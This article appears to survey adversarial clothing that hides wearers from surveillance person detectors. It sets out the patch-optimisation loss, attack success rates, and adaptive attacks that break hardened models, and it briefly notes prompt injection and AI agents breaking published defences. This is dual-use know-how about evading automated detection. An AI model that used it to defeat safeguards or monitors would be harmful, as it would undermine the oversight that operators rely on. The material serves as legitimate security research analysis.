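# Adversarial clothing against surveillance cameras that are updated after the design is known

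## How printed patterns fool person detectors, and how models are hardened

Adversarial clothing carries a computer-optimised pattern, printed over much of the body, that makes camera software miss the wearer. Many surveillance cameras now feed their video to a person detector, a model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives the box a confidence score. If the pattern lowers that score enough, the software does not log the wearer. The pattern affects only the software, and the camera still records the wearer, as TechSpot noted about noRecognition, a 2026 project that puts such patterns on people and cars.

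The vendor makes and updates the camera software, the operator (police, a shop, a city) runs it, and the evader wears the garment. The vendor can retrain the model on any known design, but the pattern on a printed shirt is fixed. This difference largely determines how long such clothing keeps working.

The artist Simon Weckert made a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes after police installed object-recognition cameras outside Kotbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes testing the shirt in front of a camera whose software put a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box vanished when he held up the shirt and came back when he pulled it away. The demonstration used one camera at close range, so it does not show how the model on the police cameras would respond.

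### From a frame to a list of boxes

YOLOv2, an older member of the YOLO family of open-source detectors, turns a frame into a list of boxes. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original, and each cell proposes five boxes. Each proposal consists of a position, a width and height, a probability that the box contains an object, and a score for each class of object, such as "person". A 416-by-416-pixel image, a common size in this research, gives a 13-by-13 grid and therefore 845 proposals. Several proposals usually land on the same person, so a clean-up step keeps the best of those that overlap.

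Single-stage detectors locate and classify objects in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that might contain an object, then classify each region. Both kinds produce a list of boxes with scores and discard any box that scores below a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real people but also causes more false detections, such as coat stands and shadows. To evade detection, a person has to get every box on their body below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

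A person detector determines whether a person is present and where, while face recognition tries to identify who it is. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes face recognition as a biometric technology that recognises a person's face as a known one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) accordingly gives attacks on human detection their own heading. Popular coverage often confuses detection with face recognition. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* (2026) opens by promising invisibility to face recognition, but later includes a warning from the technology site Digital Trends that a controlled test on one object detector cannot prove such a claim. The warning is right, because a pattern tuned to hide a torso from a detector gives no reason to expect that a separate system will fail to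 recognise an uncovered face.

### Two ways of measuring success

In an invented example, a detector scores a person at 0.89 in a plain shirt and at 0.20 in a patterned one, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.25. The software logs the person in the plain shirt but discards the box around them in the patterned one. At a threshold of 0.15, it would have logged the person in either shirt. Whether the garment works therefore depends partly on the threshold the operator chooses.

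Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the detector misses the person. If the detector's score for someone wearing the patterned shirt stays below the threshold in 80 of 100 video frames, the shirt's ASR is 80%. Researchers also count a box as a detection only if it fits the person, which usually means that the overlap between the box and the person's true outline is more than half of the total area the two cover.

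Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy across all score thresholds, so a successful attack can lower it. The calculation ranks the detector's boxes by score and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that hold a real person, recall is the share of real people found so far, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In a test with two people, for example, the detector might score the one in a plain shirt 0.89 and the one in a patterned shirt 0.20, and mistakenly box a coat stand at 0.40. Precision is then 1 at the first person and 2/3 at the second. Each person accounts for half of the recall, so AP = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. Without the coat stand, AP would be 1, even though the software would still miss the second person at a threshold of 0.25.

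The two measures can therefore disagree, and an ASR is hard to interpret without its threshold. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted only boxes that scored above 0.5. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) averaged the ASR over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

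### The 2019 patch

The research that led to these garments began at KU Leuven in Belgium, where Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made an adversarial patch, a printed image optimised to make a model miss or misclassify whatever it is placed on. The patch was about 40 centimetres square, and a person held it in front of their body on a piece of cardboard. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, clothes and pose, so a patch that hid only one person in one photograph would have been of little use.

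Their method reverses the ordinary training of a neural network. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers on a set of images are right. Thys and colleagues froze the weights and adjusted the pixels of the patch until the answers were wrong. They pasted the current patch onto photographs of pedestrians, ran YOLOv2, took the highest score that remained in the image, and calculated how each pixel of the patch would have to change to bring that score down. Repeated over many photographs, this yields one image that works on people in general. The quantity they minimised was a weighted sum:

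total loss = highest object score + α × distance from printable colours + β × difference between neighbouring pixels

Only the first term helps hide people from the detector. The second keeps the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce, and the third favours smooth transitions over pixel-level noise. Each time before pasting the patch, the researchers also rotated it a little, resized it, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise, so that it would still work when printed and filmed. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists printable colours and random transformations as aids to robustness, and smoothness as an aid to stealth.

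They then pasted finished patches onto test photographs and measured what percentage of people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4. Without a patch the figure was 100%, because they used the detector's own output as the reference. A patch of random noise lowered it to 87.14%, so covering part of the body is enough to reduce detection somewhat. The best optimised patch lowered it to 26.46%.

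A patch's effect depended heavily on which of the detector's scores it was designed to lower. The best patch lowered the score for whether a box held any object. A patch that lowered only the "person" score left 77.58% of people detected. One version that targeted both scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector tended to label it as one.

Thys and colleagues provided video of the printed patch but no success rate. The patch seemed to work well when the holder kept it in the right place. It did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

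### From patch to garment

A patch printed on a square of cardboard has little effect when the wearer turns sideways, because the camera captures only a distorted piece of it. Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University called this the segment-missing problem. Printing many copies side by side does not fully solve it, because the camera then captures parts of several copies. In the group's digital test on YOLOv2, the intact 2019 patch cut average precision from 1.000 to 0.352, but random crops from a sheet of repeated copies cut it only to 0.827.

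To solve this, they optimised a texture so that any crop of it would work. Random crops lowered AP to 0.362, nearly as far as the intact patch did, and the texture could cover cloth of any size. They had a tailor make it into clothes and filmed three people turning slowly in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Averaged over the nine thresholds, the ASR against YOLOv2 was 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt, compared with 0.092 for clothes in random colours. The attack worked better when more of the pattern was visible, so it weakened when the wearer stood side-on. From the front and back, the average ASR was close to 1.0. To detect those wearers, an operator would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.1 or below.

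The next step was to optimise patterns on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, using patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. Their printed clothes reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.94% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 19.27% for clothes designed without simulated distortions of the body model and 0.00% for random camouflage. A busy print alone therefore did not fool this detector.

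*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. In rendered images, the pattern reached an attack success rate of 97.5% against YOLOv5. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, designed to attack an earlier model, scored 12.6% in the same test, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. When the 2019 pattern was repeated over the whole outfit, it scored 62.1%, so much of the patch's failure came from how little of the body it covered rather than from the newer detector.

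Distance still reduces the attack success rate, which fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine for the tiled camouflage. A camera above a public square may well be farther away than that. Wang and colleagues report a success rate above 90% at most viewing angles for printed clothes. As with the other garments, this figure comes from the team that designed the clothes.

### What the designer knows about the model

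The method of Thys and colleagues needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights, because the optimiser has to trace the score back through the network to the pixels. With black-box access the designer sees at most the model's outputs, which can be enough to design a pattern by trial and error. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert said he generated a candidate pattern, showed it to the detector, measured how confidently it still found the person, and adjusted the pattern until the confidence collapsed. This process needs only the detector's scores. Weckert ran it on YOLO, which anyone can download, but an outsider can rarely get even the scores from an operator's camera.

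An evader who cannot query the camera has to rely on transfer, the success of a pattern made for one model against a different model. Results are uneven. Hu and colleagues list weak transfer as a limitation of their texture. Wang and colleagues tested their patterns on ten detectors and highlight the one made for YOLOv8, which achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.2% on FCOS, 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, a 2026 model. They chose which pairings to highlight, so these figures probably overstate how well the method usually transfers. Still, a pattern can work on a model its designer never used, though it is hard to predict from the names of the two models how much effectiveness it will lose.

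Researchers call an attack on a hardened model non-adaptive if it was optimised against the original model, and adaptive if it was optimised against the hardened one. Adaptive attacks can be far more successful. Zhang and colleagues filmed two people in clothes optimised against an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The clothes had an attack success rate of 96.09% against that detector and 5.47% against a hardened version. The team then optimised new clothes against the hardened version, and those reached 76.56%.

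The last two numbers favour opposite sides, and which one applies depends on whether the shirt or the model was updated last. A shirt printed before the vendor's update is a non-adaptive attack on the updated model, however clever its design. A shirt designed after the update can be adaptive if the designer has the new model or a close copy of it. Most laboratory studies grant that access. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for instance, benchmarks 11 defences against patches built with full (white-box) access, in order to measure the worst case. Success rates obtained that way are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for a camera whose model the evader has never seen.

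### Three families of hardening

Hardening is any change to a model, or to how it processes its input, that makes adversarial patterns less effective. Most methods belong to one of three families.

Adversarial training means training the model on images that contain attacks, so that it learns to give the right answer despite them. The hardened detector that Zhang and colleagues tested was trained this way.

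Patch detection leaves the person detector unchanged and adds a step that looks for an adversarial pattern in the image, then masks the pattern or raises an alert. Some versions look for unusually busy texture, while others use a second network trained to recognize patches.

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can defeat it on a given image. These limits are usually on the size and number of patches, so the proof may not apply to a pattern that covers a shirt and trousers.

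## The case that the operator wins by moving last

On one view, the camera's operator wins because the evader has to choose a pattern first. Once a patterned garment is on sale or in the news, the vendor of the camera's software can study it and build a model that works despite the pattern, while the garment's owners cannot change it. A shirt that hides its wearer this month may fail the next, and the wearer will probably not find out.

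*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) argues in passing that wearable patterns are "easily broken" by anyone who updates the model, because the designer needs white-box access to the exact model in use. That overstates the requirement, since some patterns also work on models their designers never used. The conclusion may still hold, because a designer cannot test a pattern on a model that the vendor will train after obtaining the pattern.

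### A game in two moves

Let s(g, m) be the evasion rate, the share of occasions on which a person wearing garment g escapes detection by model m. The evader wants this rate to be high and the operator wants it to be low. An invented example has two garments, A and B, and two models, one hardened against A and the other against B. Each garment evades the model hardened against it 5% of the time and the other model 75% of the time.

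| | Model hardened to A | Model hardened to B |
|---|---|---|
| Garment A | 5% | 75% |
| Garment B | 75% | 5% |

Suppose the evader moves first and puts on garment A. The operator sees it and installs the model hardened to A, so the evasion rate is 5%. The rate is no higher with garment B, because the operator then installs the other model. The most the evader can guarantee by moving first is therefore 5%.

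Now suppose the operator moves first and installs the model hardened to A. The evader sees this, wears B and evades 75% of the time. If the operator installs the other model first, the evader wears A and also evades 75% of the time. The garments and models are the same as before, so the difference of 70 percentage points comes entirely from the order of moves.

Moving first can never help the evader in a game like this, whatever the numbers in the table. For any garment g and any model m,

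min over m′ of s(g, m′) ≤ s(g, m) ≤ max over g′ of s(g′, m)

The left side is the garment's worst result against any model, which cannot be higher than its result against this one. The right side is the best result that any garment achieves against model m, which cannot be lower than the result of this garment. The left side does not depend on m, and the right side does not depend on g. The inequality therefore still holds for the garment with the highest left side and the model with the lowest right side:

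max over g of min over m of s(g, m) ≤ min over m of max over g of s(g, m)

The left side is now what the evader can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is what the evader gets by moving second. This assumes the evader commits to one garment rather than picking one at random from several.

The two sides can also be equal. If the vendor adds a model that limits both garments to 5% evasion, the evader gets 5% in either order, and the operator no longer needs to move last. If instead a designer finds a garment C that evades both of the original models 60% of the time, the evader can guarantee 60% by moving first, and moving last gains the operator only 15 points. The mathematics determines who benefits from moving last but not by how much. For the operator to win, the vendor must be able to find a model for every garment that brings that garment's evasion rate close to zero.

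The invented numbers are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured when they tested old and newly designed clothes against a hardened detector. Those two results fill one column of such a table but don't show whether the vendor could have hardened the detector again to defeat the new clothes.

### Which side moves last

In practice both sides can keep moving, so it is not obvious which moves last. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who adjust their behaviour to get the result they want from an algorithm. Earlier work assumed that the algorithm's owner moves first and everyone else responds, but the paper shows that the order depends on how often each side updates.

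The paper's running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays unchanged for many months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version. If its owner retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they have to write emails that will do well after the filter has reacted. The paper proves, under certain assumptions about how both sides learn, that the side with much slower updates ends up as the first mover.

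Someone who owns a single patterned shirt can't respond to a camera update without getting another shirt. A vendor who retrained the model every month would therefore move last against that person, although how often vendors actually update deployed cameras is a separate question. If a vendor left a model in place for years, anyone able to print a new shirt could move last instead.

Zrnic and colleagues also found cases in which both sides do better when the public is the slower side. That cannot happen in the garment game described above, because any change in evasion helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other.

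An earlier model is more favourable to the evader. Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, modelled a contest over social media photos in which neither side sees the other's choice. The user alters a photo slightly to prevent recognition, and the recogniser tries to undo this by blurring, shifting or cropping the image or adding noise. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that the user has a strategy that guarantees a minimum rate of misrecognition, whichever countermeasure the recogniser picks.

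The guarantee covers only a fixed model and a list of countermeasures known to both sides. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the list may grow as technology improves and that their framework can do little about unknown strategies. Next year's detector is an unknown strategy, so the guarantee is of little use to someone buying a shirt today.

### Fawkes and LowKey

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) is the closest formal study of a contest in which one side commits early, though it deals with photos rather than clothing. It examines Fawkes and LowKey, two tools people use to alter their photos before posting them online. Some companies collect such photos to build face recognition systems. These systems compare a new photo, perhaps from a security camera, with the photos they already have to find the closest match.

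Face recognition models turn each photo into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and treat photos with similar vectors as the same person. Fawkes makes small changes to a photo that push its vector towards someone else's. The vector of an unaltered picture of the user then no longer resembles those of the user's altered photos in the database. Researchers call this data poisoning because it corrupts the photos the system learns from, not the new picture.

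Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago reported that their tool, Fawkes, gave more than 95% protection against facial recognition, and 100% in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, got much worse results for Fawkes when they tested it on a larger collection of photos. Amazon's service placed the right person among its 50 closest matches for 94.9% of Fawkes users' photos, compared with 95.4% for people with no protection. At its release, their own tool, LowKey, cut this to 2.4%, and Microsoft's service recognised only 0.1% of LowKey users' photos. The designers did not know how either company's system worked, so LowKey computes its changes against four recognition models at once, both with and without blur, to make them more likely to work on an unfamiliar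 model.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that such a success cannot last. Earlier studies modeled a single exchange in which the user alters the photos, the trainer builds a model, and the researchers measure its error. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues instead model repeated rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, the trainer adds them to the old ones, and both may change their methods, but the user cannot alter photos the trainer already has.

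A trainer who finds a method that resists the version of the tool from two years ago can build the model on photos from that period and ignore everything posted since. This works because faces change slowly. The paper cites research in which a model trained on pictures of people at 20 could reliably recognise them at 30. A better version of the tool protects only new photos, which the trainer no longer needs. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race.

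### The trainer who adapts

To test the argument, the researchers used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered 70% of that person's photos, which represented pictures posted online. They then tested whether the system could identify the same person in the other 30%, which were unaltered. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. The tools worked against WebFace, a standard recognition model, which had an error rate of 55–77% for people who used them and 8% for people who did not.

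One kind of trainer studies the photo-altering tools, in this case LowKey and Fawkes. Both are public, so the researchers ran them on photos of 265 other celebrities and trained the model to give each person's original and altered photos the same name. They didn't need to know how the tools worked internally. The error rate for protected users then fell to that of everyone else, which *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the study, puts at 5–8%. A single model resisted LowKey and two versions of Fawkes.

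In ordinary adversarial training, the attack keeps changing in response to the model, which makes training hard. Here the attack was fixed before training began. The pattern on a shirt already on sale is also fixed, which is the main reason to think a vendor could counter it.

The same knowledge let the researchers detect who had used a tool. They trained a model on altered and unaltered photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. Its precision and recall were both 99.8%. A detector trained on one tool can sometimes catch another. One trained only on Fawkes photos was 99.4% accurate on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey was only 71.9% accurate on Fawkes.

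### The trainer who waits

Another kind of trainer switches to a newer model without ever looking at the tools. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the model it targeted. A new version from April 2021 caused 100% error on its own target and also worked on several older models, but it failed against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. The adapted model made errors on 16% of LowKey users' photos, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones.

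*FaceCure*, the code by ftramer released with the study, includes results for a single actor that show the same pattern more starkly than the averages do. The table gives the share of his unaltered photos that each system got wrong.

| Trainer's model | Photos protected with Fawkes | Photos protected with LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 97% | 94% |
| MagFace | 0% | 100% |
| CLIP | not reported | 24% |
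| Model trained on the tools' output | 3% | 3% |

These results are weaker evidence for waiting than they look. MagFace came out a month before the new version of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tools failed against models that their makers had not targeted, and those models were not always newer than the tools.

To test the effect of time more directly, the researchers altered ordinary photos of objects to fool four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015, then showed the photos to 14 later ones. A model from December 2015 classified 76% of the original photos correctly but only 8% of the altered ones. A model from October 2020 got 83% of the originals and 57% of the altered photos right. The attack was much weaker after five years, but it still lowered the newest model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Progress was uneven, since one model from May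 2018 got 49% of the altered photos right and one from October 2019 only 34%. A trainer who waits can therefore expect an old attack to weaken, but can't count on any particular new model to defeat it.

Hardened models often make more mistakes on ordinary images, which might deter an operator from using them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by running two models. MagFace processed each photo first, and a more robust model took over only when MagFace had low confidence in its result. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered photos and still resisted the tools.

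The experiments used curated collections of photos and one protected user at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. Other choices favoured the user. The photos were cropped and of a fixed size, so the tools were not tested against unknown processing, and the researchers counted only the system's first guess, while police may be content with a list of 50 candidates. The paper concludes that people who want protection from face recognition need legislation. According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion.

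Ben Zhao, who helped make Fawkes, had told UChicago CS that others might find short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. The experiments are strong evidence against his prediction for photos already online. Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people, because someone training a face recognition model can use pictures posted before such tools existed.

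### Where the comparison with clothing holds

Some of this applies directly to clothing. A printed pattern, like a posted photo, can't be changed after it is released. Sellers and researchers publish their designs, so a surveillance vendor can obtain them as easily as the researchers obtained Fawkes. The model stays hidden in both cases, and someone who walks past a camera in a patterned shirt learns no more about whether it worked than someone who posts an altered photo.

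But the most thorough study supporting the operator's case, by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, excludes clothing from its argument. They write that when people alter their appearance in front of the camera, the contest favours the evader, because the defender has to commit to a defence and the evader can adapt to it. They name the 2019 printed patch by Thys and colleagues as an attack of this type.

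The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the garment from the person. A posted photo stays in the trainer's collection permanently, so if its protection later fails, it exposes its owner even if all later photos are perfectly protected. A shirt that stops working can be thrown away. The operator's update defeats the shirt, but an evader with the skill and means to replace it can start again. Most buyers of a mass-produced shirt have neither, so the claim that the operator wins by moving last fits them better than it fits a specialist who designs a new pattern for each outing.

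Some of the trainer's other advantages also do not carry over. One unaltered photo can ruin the protection that Fawkes or LowKey gives, because the system can match new pictures to it. A person detector does not match anyone to a database, so a picture of the wearer in plain clothes does not help the operator in the same way. The trainer in the study could also generate altered photos automatically, while a vendor has to film a garment on real people or simulate how it folds and looks from different angles and in different light.

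The evidence that newer detectors defeat older patterns is also weaker for clothes than for photos. Wang and colleagues tested the 2019 pattern, repeated over a whole outfit, and their own camouflage against a newer detector than the one they were made for. Both still worked more than 60% of the time. A vendor who only installs the next detector may therefore leave much of the problem in place. Training the detector on the pattern is more likely to work, at least if the results from photos also hold for clothes.

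### Stored footage

An operator who keeps recordings can also move last by searching them with a different model long after the wearer was filmed. The garment then has to defeat the model running on the day and every other model the operator might use before the recording is deleted.

In the earlier example, someone who wears garment A past a camera whose model is hardened to B has a 75% chance of evading detection. Two weeks later the operator obtains the model hardened to A and runs it on the old video. Garment A has only a 5% chance of evading that model, so the chance of escaping both searches is at most 5%. In general, the chance of escaping every search is no higher than the garment's lowest evasion rate against any of the models used.

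A hardened model can also search stored video, so the operator's advantage depends on how long it keeps recordings. If a design appears on 1 March, the vendor has a hardened model on 1 June, and the operator deletes recordings after 30 days, the archive on 1 June goes back only to 2 May. Recordings of people wearing the design in March or April are gone, but a search could still find those who wore it in the last 30 days. If the operator kept recordings for a year, the new model could find all of these people. The operator would not have to update the cameras, because any suitable computer can process stored video.

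In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, who leads the noRecognition project, covered an old Toyota Yaris in one of the project's patterns and had it pass a camera made by Flock, a company that also sells licence-plate readers. According to the project's account, reported by the Italian news site Assodigitale, the camera raised no alert but the system kept the video. The project has not published the alert logs, so outsiders cannot check whether the camera raised an alert. Even if it didn't, the operator could search the saved video again after updating the software.

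A late detection is less useful than a live one. It can help an investigator find out who crossed a square last month, provided that the face or something else in the picture identifies the person, but it comes too late for a guard to stop someone at the door. Re-analysis also takes computing time, and an operator needs some reason to run it on footage in which the software found nothing. It therefore matters most to people who fear an investigation, such as those who attended a protest, and least to someone who only wants to avoid an immediate alert.

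### Why the CV Dazzle looks stopped working

The best-known example of camouflage that became obsolete is CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey created in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. He used make-up and hairstyles to hide faces from Viola-Jones, a face detector widely used at the time, so that recognition systems would have no detected face to identify.

Viola-Jones checks each part of an image in 20 to 25 stages, looking for a typical arrangement of light and dark areas, such as dark eyes on either side of a lighter nose bridge. Harvey's designs reversed some of these contrasts and broke up the symmetry of the face. In his tests on still photos, all five early looks defeated the detector's three frontal-face versions, and four also defeated its profile version.

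Harvey writes on his project page, *CV Dazzle*, that the security industry gradually stopped using Viola-Jones, probably between 2013 and 2016. Face recognition systems now find faces with neural networks, which do not rely on the same simple contrasts. Since 2016, he has advised people not to use the first five looks. He writes that all camouflage has a "window of opportunity", which has passed for those looks. He thinks people who report that CV Dazzle does not work most likely tried an old look on a new algorithm.

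On Harvey's account, the looks failed much as an old attack fails against a detector trained after it. Vendors replaced the detector whose particular weaknesses the patterns exploited, and the patterns became useless. Harvey does not say that vendors studied his designs or trained against them. If his approximate dates are right, the looks lasted between three and six years. Someone they hid from detection in 2012 would have been easy to find by 2017, both on new cameras and in old pictures run through a new detector.

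Harvey draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. On his page, he insists that CV Dazzle is a technique and not a fixed pattern, and he offers two looks from 2020 that he designed against neural networks. This leaves room for an evader who keeps designing. But in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021), he calls neural networks "anti-fragile" and says that attacking them makes them stronger, because their makers mostly use such attacks to fortify them. That is nearly the operator's full case, and it goes beyond the history of CV Dazzle, in which nobody had to learn anything from the attack.

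### What has to be true for the operator to win

The operator wins by moving last only if someone on the operator's side sees the design, the vendor retrains the model, the update reaches the camera, and the retrained model resists the design. If any of these steps fails, the garment keeps some or all of its effect.

Suppose that each of the first three conditions has an 80% probability, independently of the others. The wearer then meets a hardened camera about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the toy example, the garment evades a hardened camera 5% of the time and an unhardened one 75% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.51 × 5% + 0.49 × 75%, or about 39%. Conditions that each seem likely can still leave the wearer a fair chance. If hardening lowered the evasion rate only to 40%, the garment would succeed about 57% of the time.

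The first condition is the easiest to meet when the garment is sold in a shop or the pattern is published in a research paper. It matters less than it seems, since CV Dazzle failed even though there is no sign that vendors responded to it. The third condition matters less for an operator with a long archive of recordings, because a hardened model can search them without running on a camera.

Retraining is less certain to happen. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a trainer might be reluctant to adopt a more robust but slightly less accurate model if only a small minority of people are trying to fool it. Their two-model system avoids most of that loss of accuracy for face recognition, but a vendor would still have to decide that countering a few patterned shirts is worth the work.

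*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules in a security context should offer at least one realistic example that fits them. For the full sequence, that example would be a vendor that saw a garment, trained against it and updated its cameras, after which the garment stopped working. CV Dazzle is a real case but lacks the deliberate response. The experiments on Fawkes and LowKey include the response, but they were laboratory tests on photos. The condition with the least evidence in these sources is that training against a pattern works as well on a moving, folded garment as it did on altered portraits.

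## The case that hardening lags behind new patterns

The opposing view is that vendors harden their models against the last pattern while evaders move on to the next. How much this helps the evader depends on the response lag, the time from a design's first exposure to the day a hardened model runs on the camera. If a new design appears every six months and the lag is four months, someone who always wears the latest design faces a model hardened against it only a third of the time. Slower camera updates would lengthen the lag and lower that share.

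The argument assumes that a model hardened against one design remains vulnerable to the next. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, usually with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A patterned shirt applies the same attack with a large, visible print.

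### Defences that later attacks broke

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them. One method added a category for adversarial images and retrained the classifier to use it. On pictures of handwritten digits, the retrained model caught 98.5% of the attacks they had built for the original model. They then built new attacks for the retrained model, and all of them succeeded while having to alter the images only about 10% more than the earlier attacks did.

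Another method ran each image through the network many times, switching off different parts of the network at random, and flagged the image if the results varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on this method failed, and the method still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the problem to the formula their attack was minimising, rewrote it, and fooled the method 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. Even the better attack had to alter colour photos about five times as much as an attack on an undefended model, so they considered this the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

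Many of the original papers used weak attacks or tested only on handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photos. Detection rates can also mislead when researchers leave out false alarms. On small colour photos, the retrained classifier could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had just accepted. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's output. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient, so the usual attacks failed even though images that would fool the model still existed. The researchers calculated or approximated the gradient in other ways, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

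One of these defences resized each image at random and added a border before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image, which reduced its accuracy to zero.

The two defences that did not disrupt the gradient both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. The stronger one classified 47% of small colour photos correctly under attack. That is much better than zero, but an ordinary model gets about 95% right when it isn't under attack.

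Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no new defences were tested in 2017 against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. A third were tested this way in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The researchers still circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. One team had combined four goals in a single formula, which made its attack unlikely to achieve all of them. A simpler attack reduced that defence's accuracy on small colour photos to 0%, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

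Some defences fell less far. One detector's accuracy under attack dropped from 30% to 11%, and a related classifier's from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical", because the tools for a better test already existed.

These studies are old, but the problem has continued. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also asked AI agents to break 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent had a 21% success rate. The agents used models that are now well out of date, so today's could probably do better. Such agents could let people without a research background design adaptive attacks for clothing, if they can get the defence's code.

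*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Weak testing has also spread to newer fields such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many academic tests of prompt-injection defences still use non-adaptive attacks. The closest parallel in clothing is the single outfit that Zhang and colleagues used to evade nine hardened detectors.

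A vendor could easily repeat the mistake of 2017 by retraining its detector on every patterned shirt on the market, finding that it now detects 98% of the wearers, and concluding that it had solved the problem. That result would be little evidence that the detector could handle a shirt with a new pattern. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

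### Who moved last in these studies

The record is less favourable to the evader than it looks, because in every case the researchers could keep adjusting their attack against a finished defence until it worked. Someone who bought a shirt before the vendor's latest update is wearing a pattern designed before the defence was finished. For that person, the more relevant result from 2017 is that the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of the attacks built for its predecessor.

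The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that a vendor can harden a model permanently, but little reason to think that any particular garment will keep working. They also concern academic prototypes, and Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the defences they broke.

Keeping the model secret may not be enough to protect a vendor. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew which defence was in use but had no access to the trained model. This attacker trained a substitute model on different data and designed attacks against it. On handwritten digits, these attacks fooled the randomised defence 90% of the time. An evader could try the same against a camera, but would need to know how the vendor had hardened it and would still have to make a new garment after each change.

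Researchers who claim to have broken a defence can make mistakes too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had reportedly reduced a defence's accuracy to almost nothing. The attack had changed pixels by up to 20 times the permitted amount. When the attack was kept within the limit, the defence was still vulnerable but performed significantly better than originally reported.

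### The supply of new patterns

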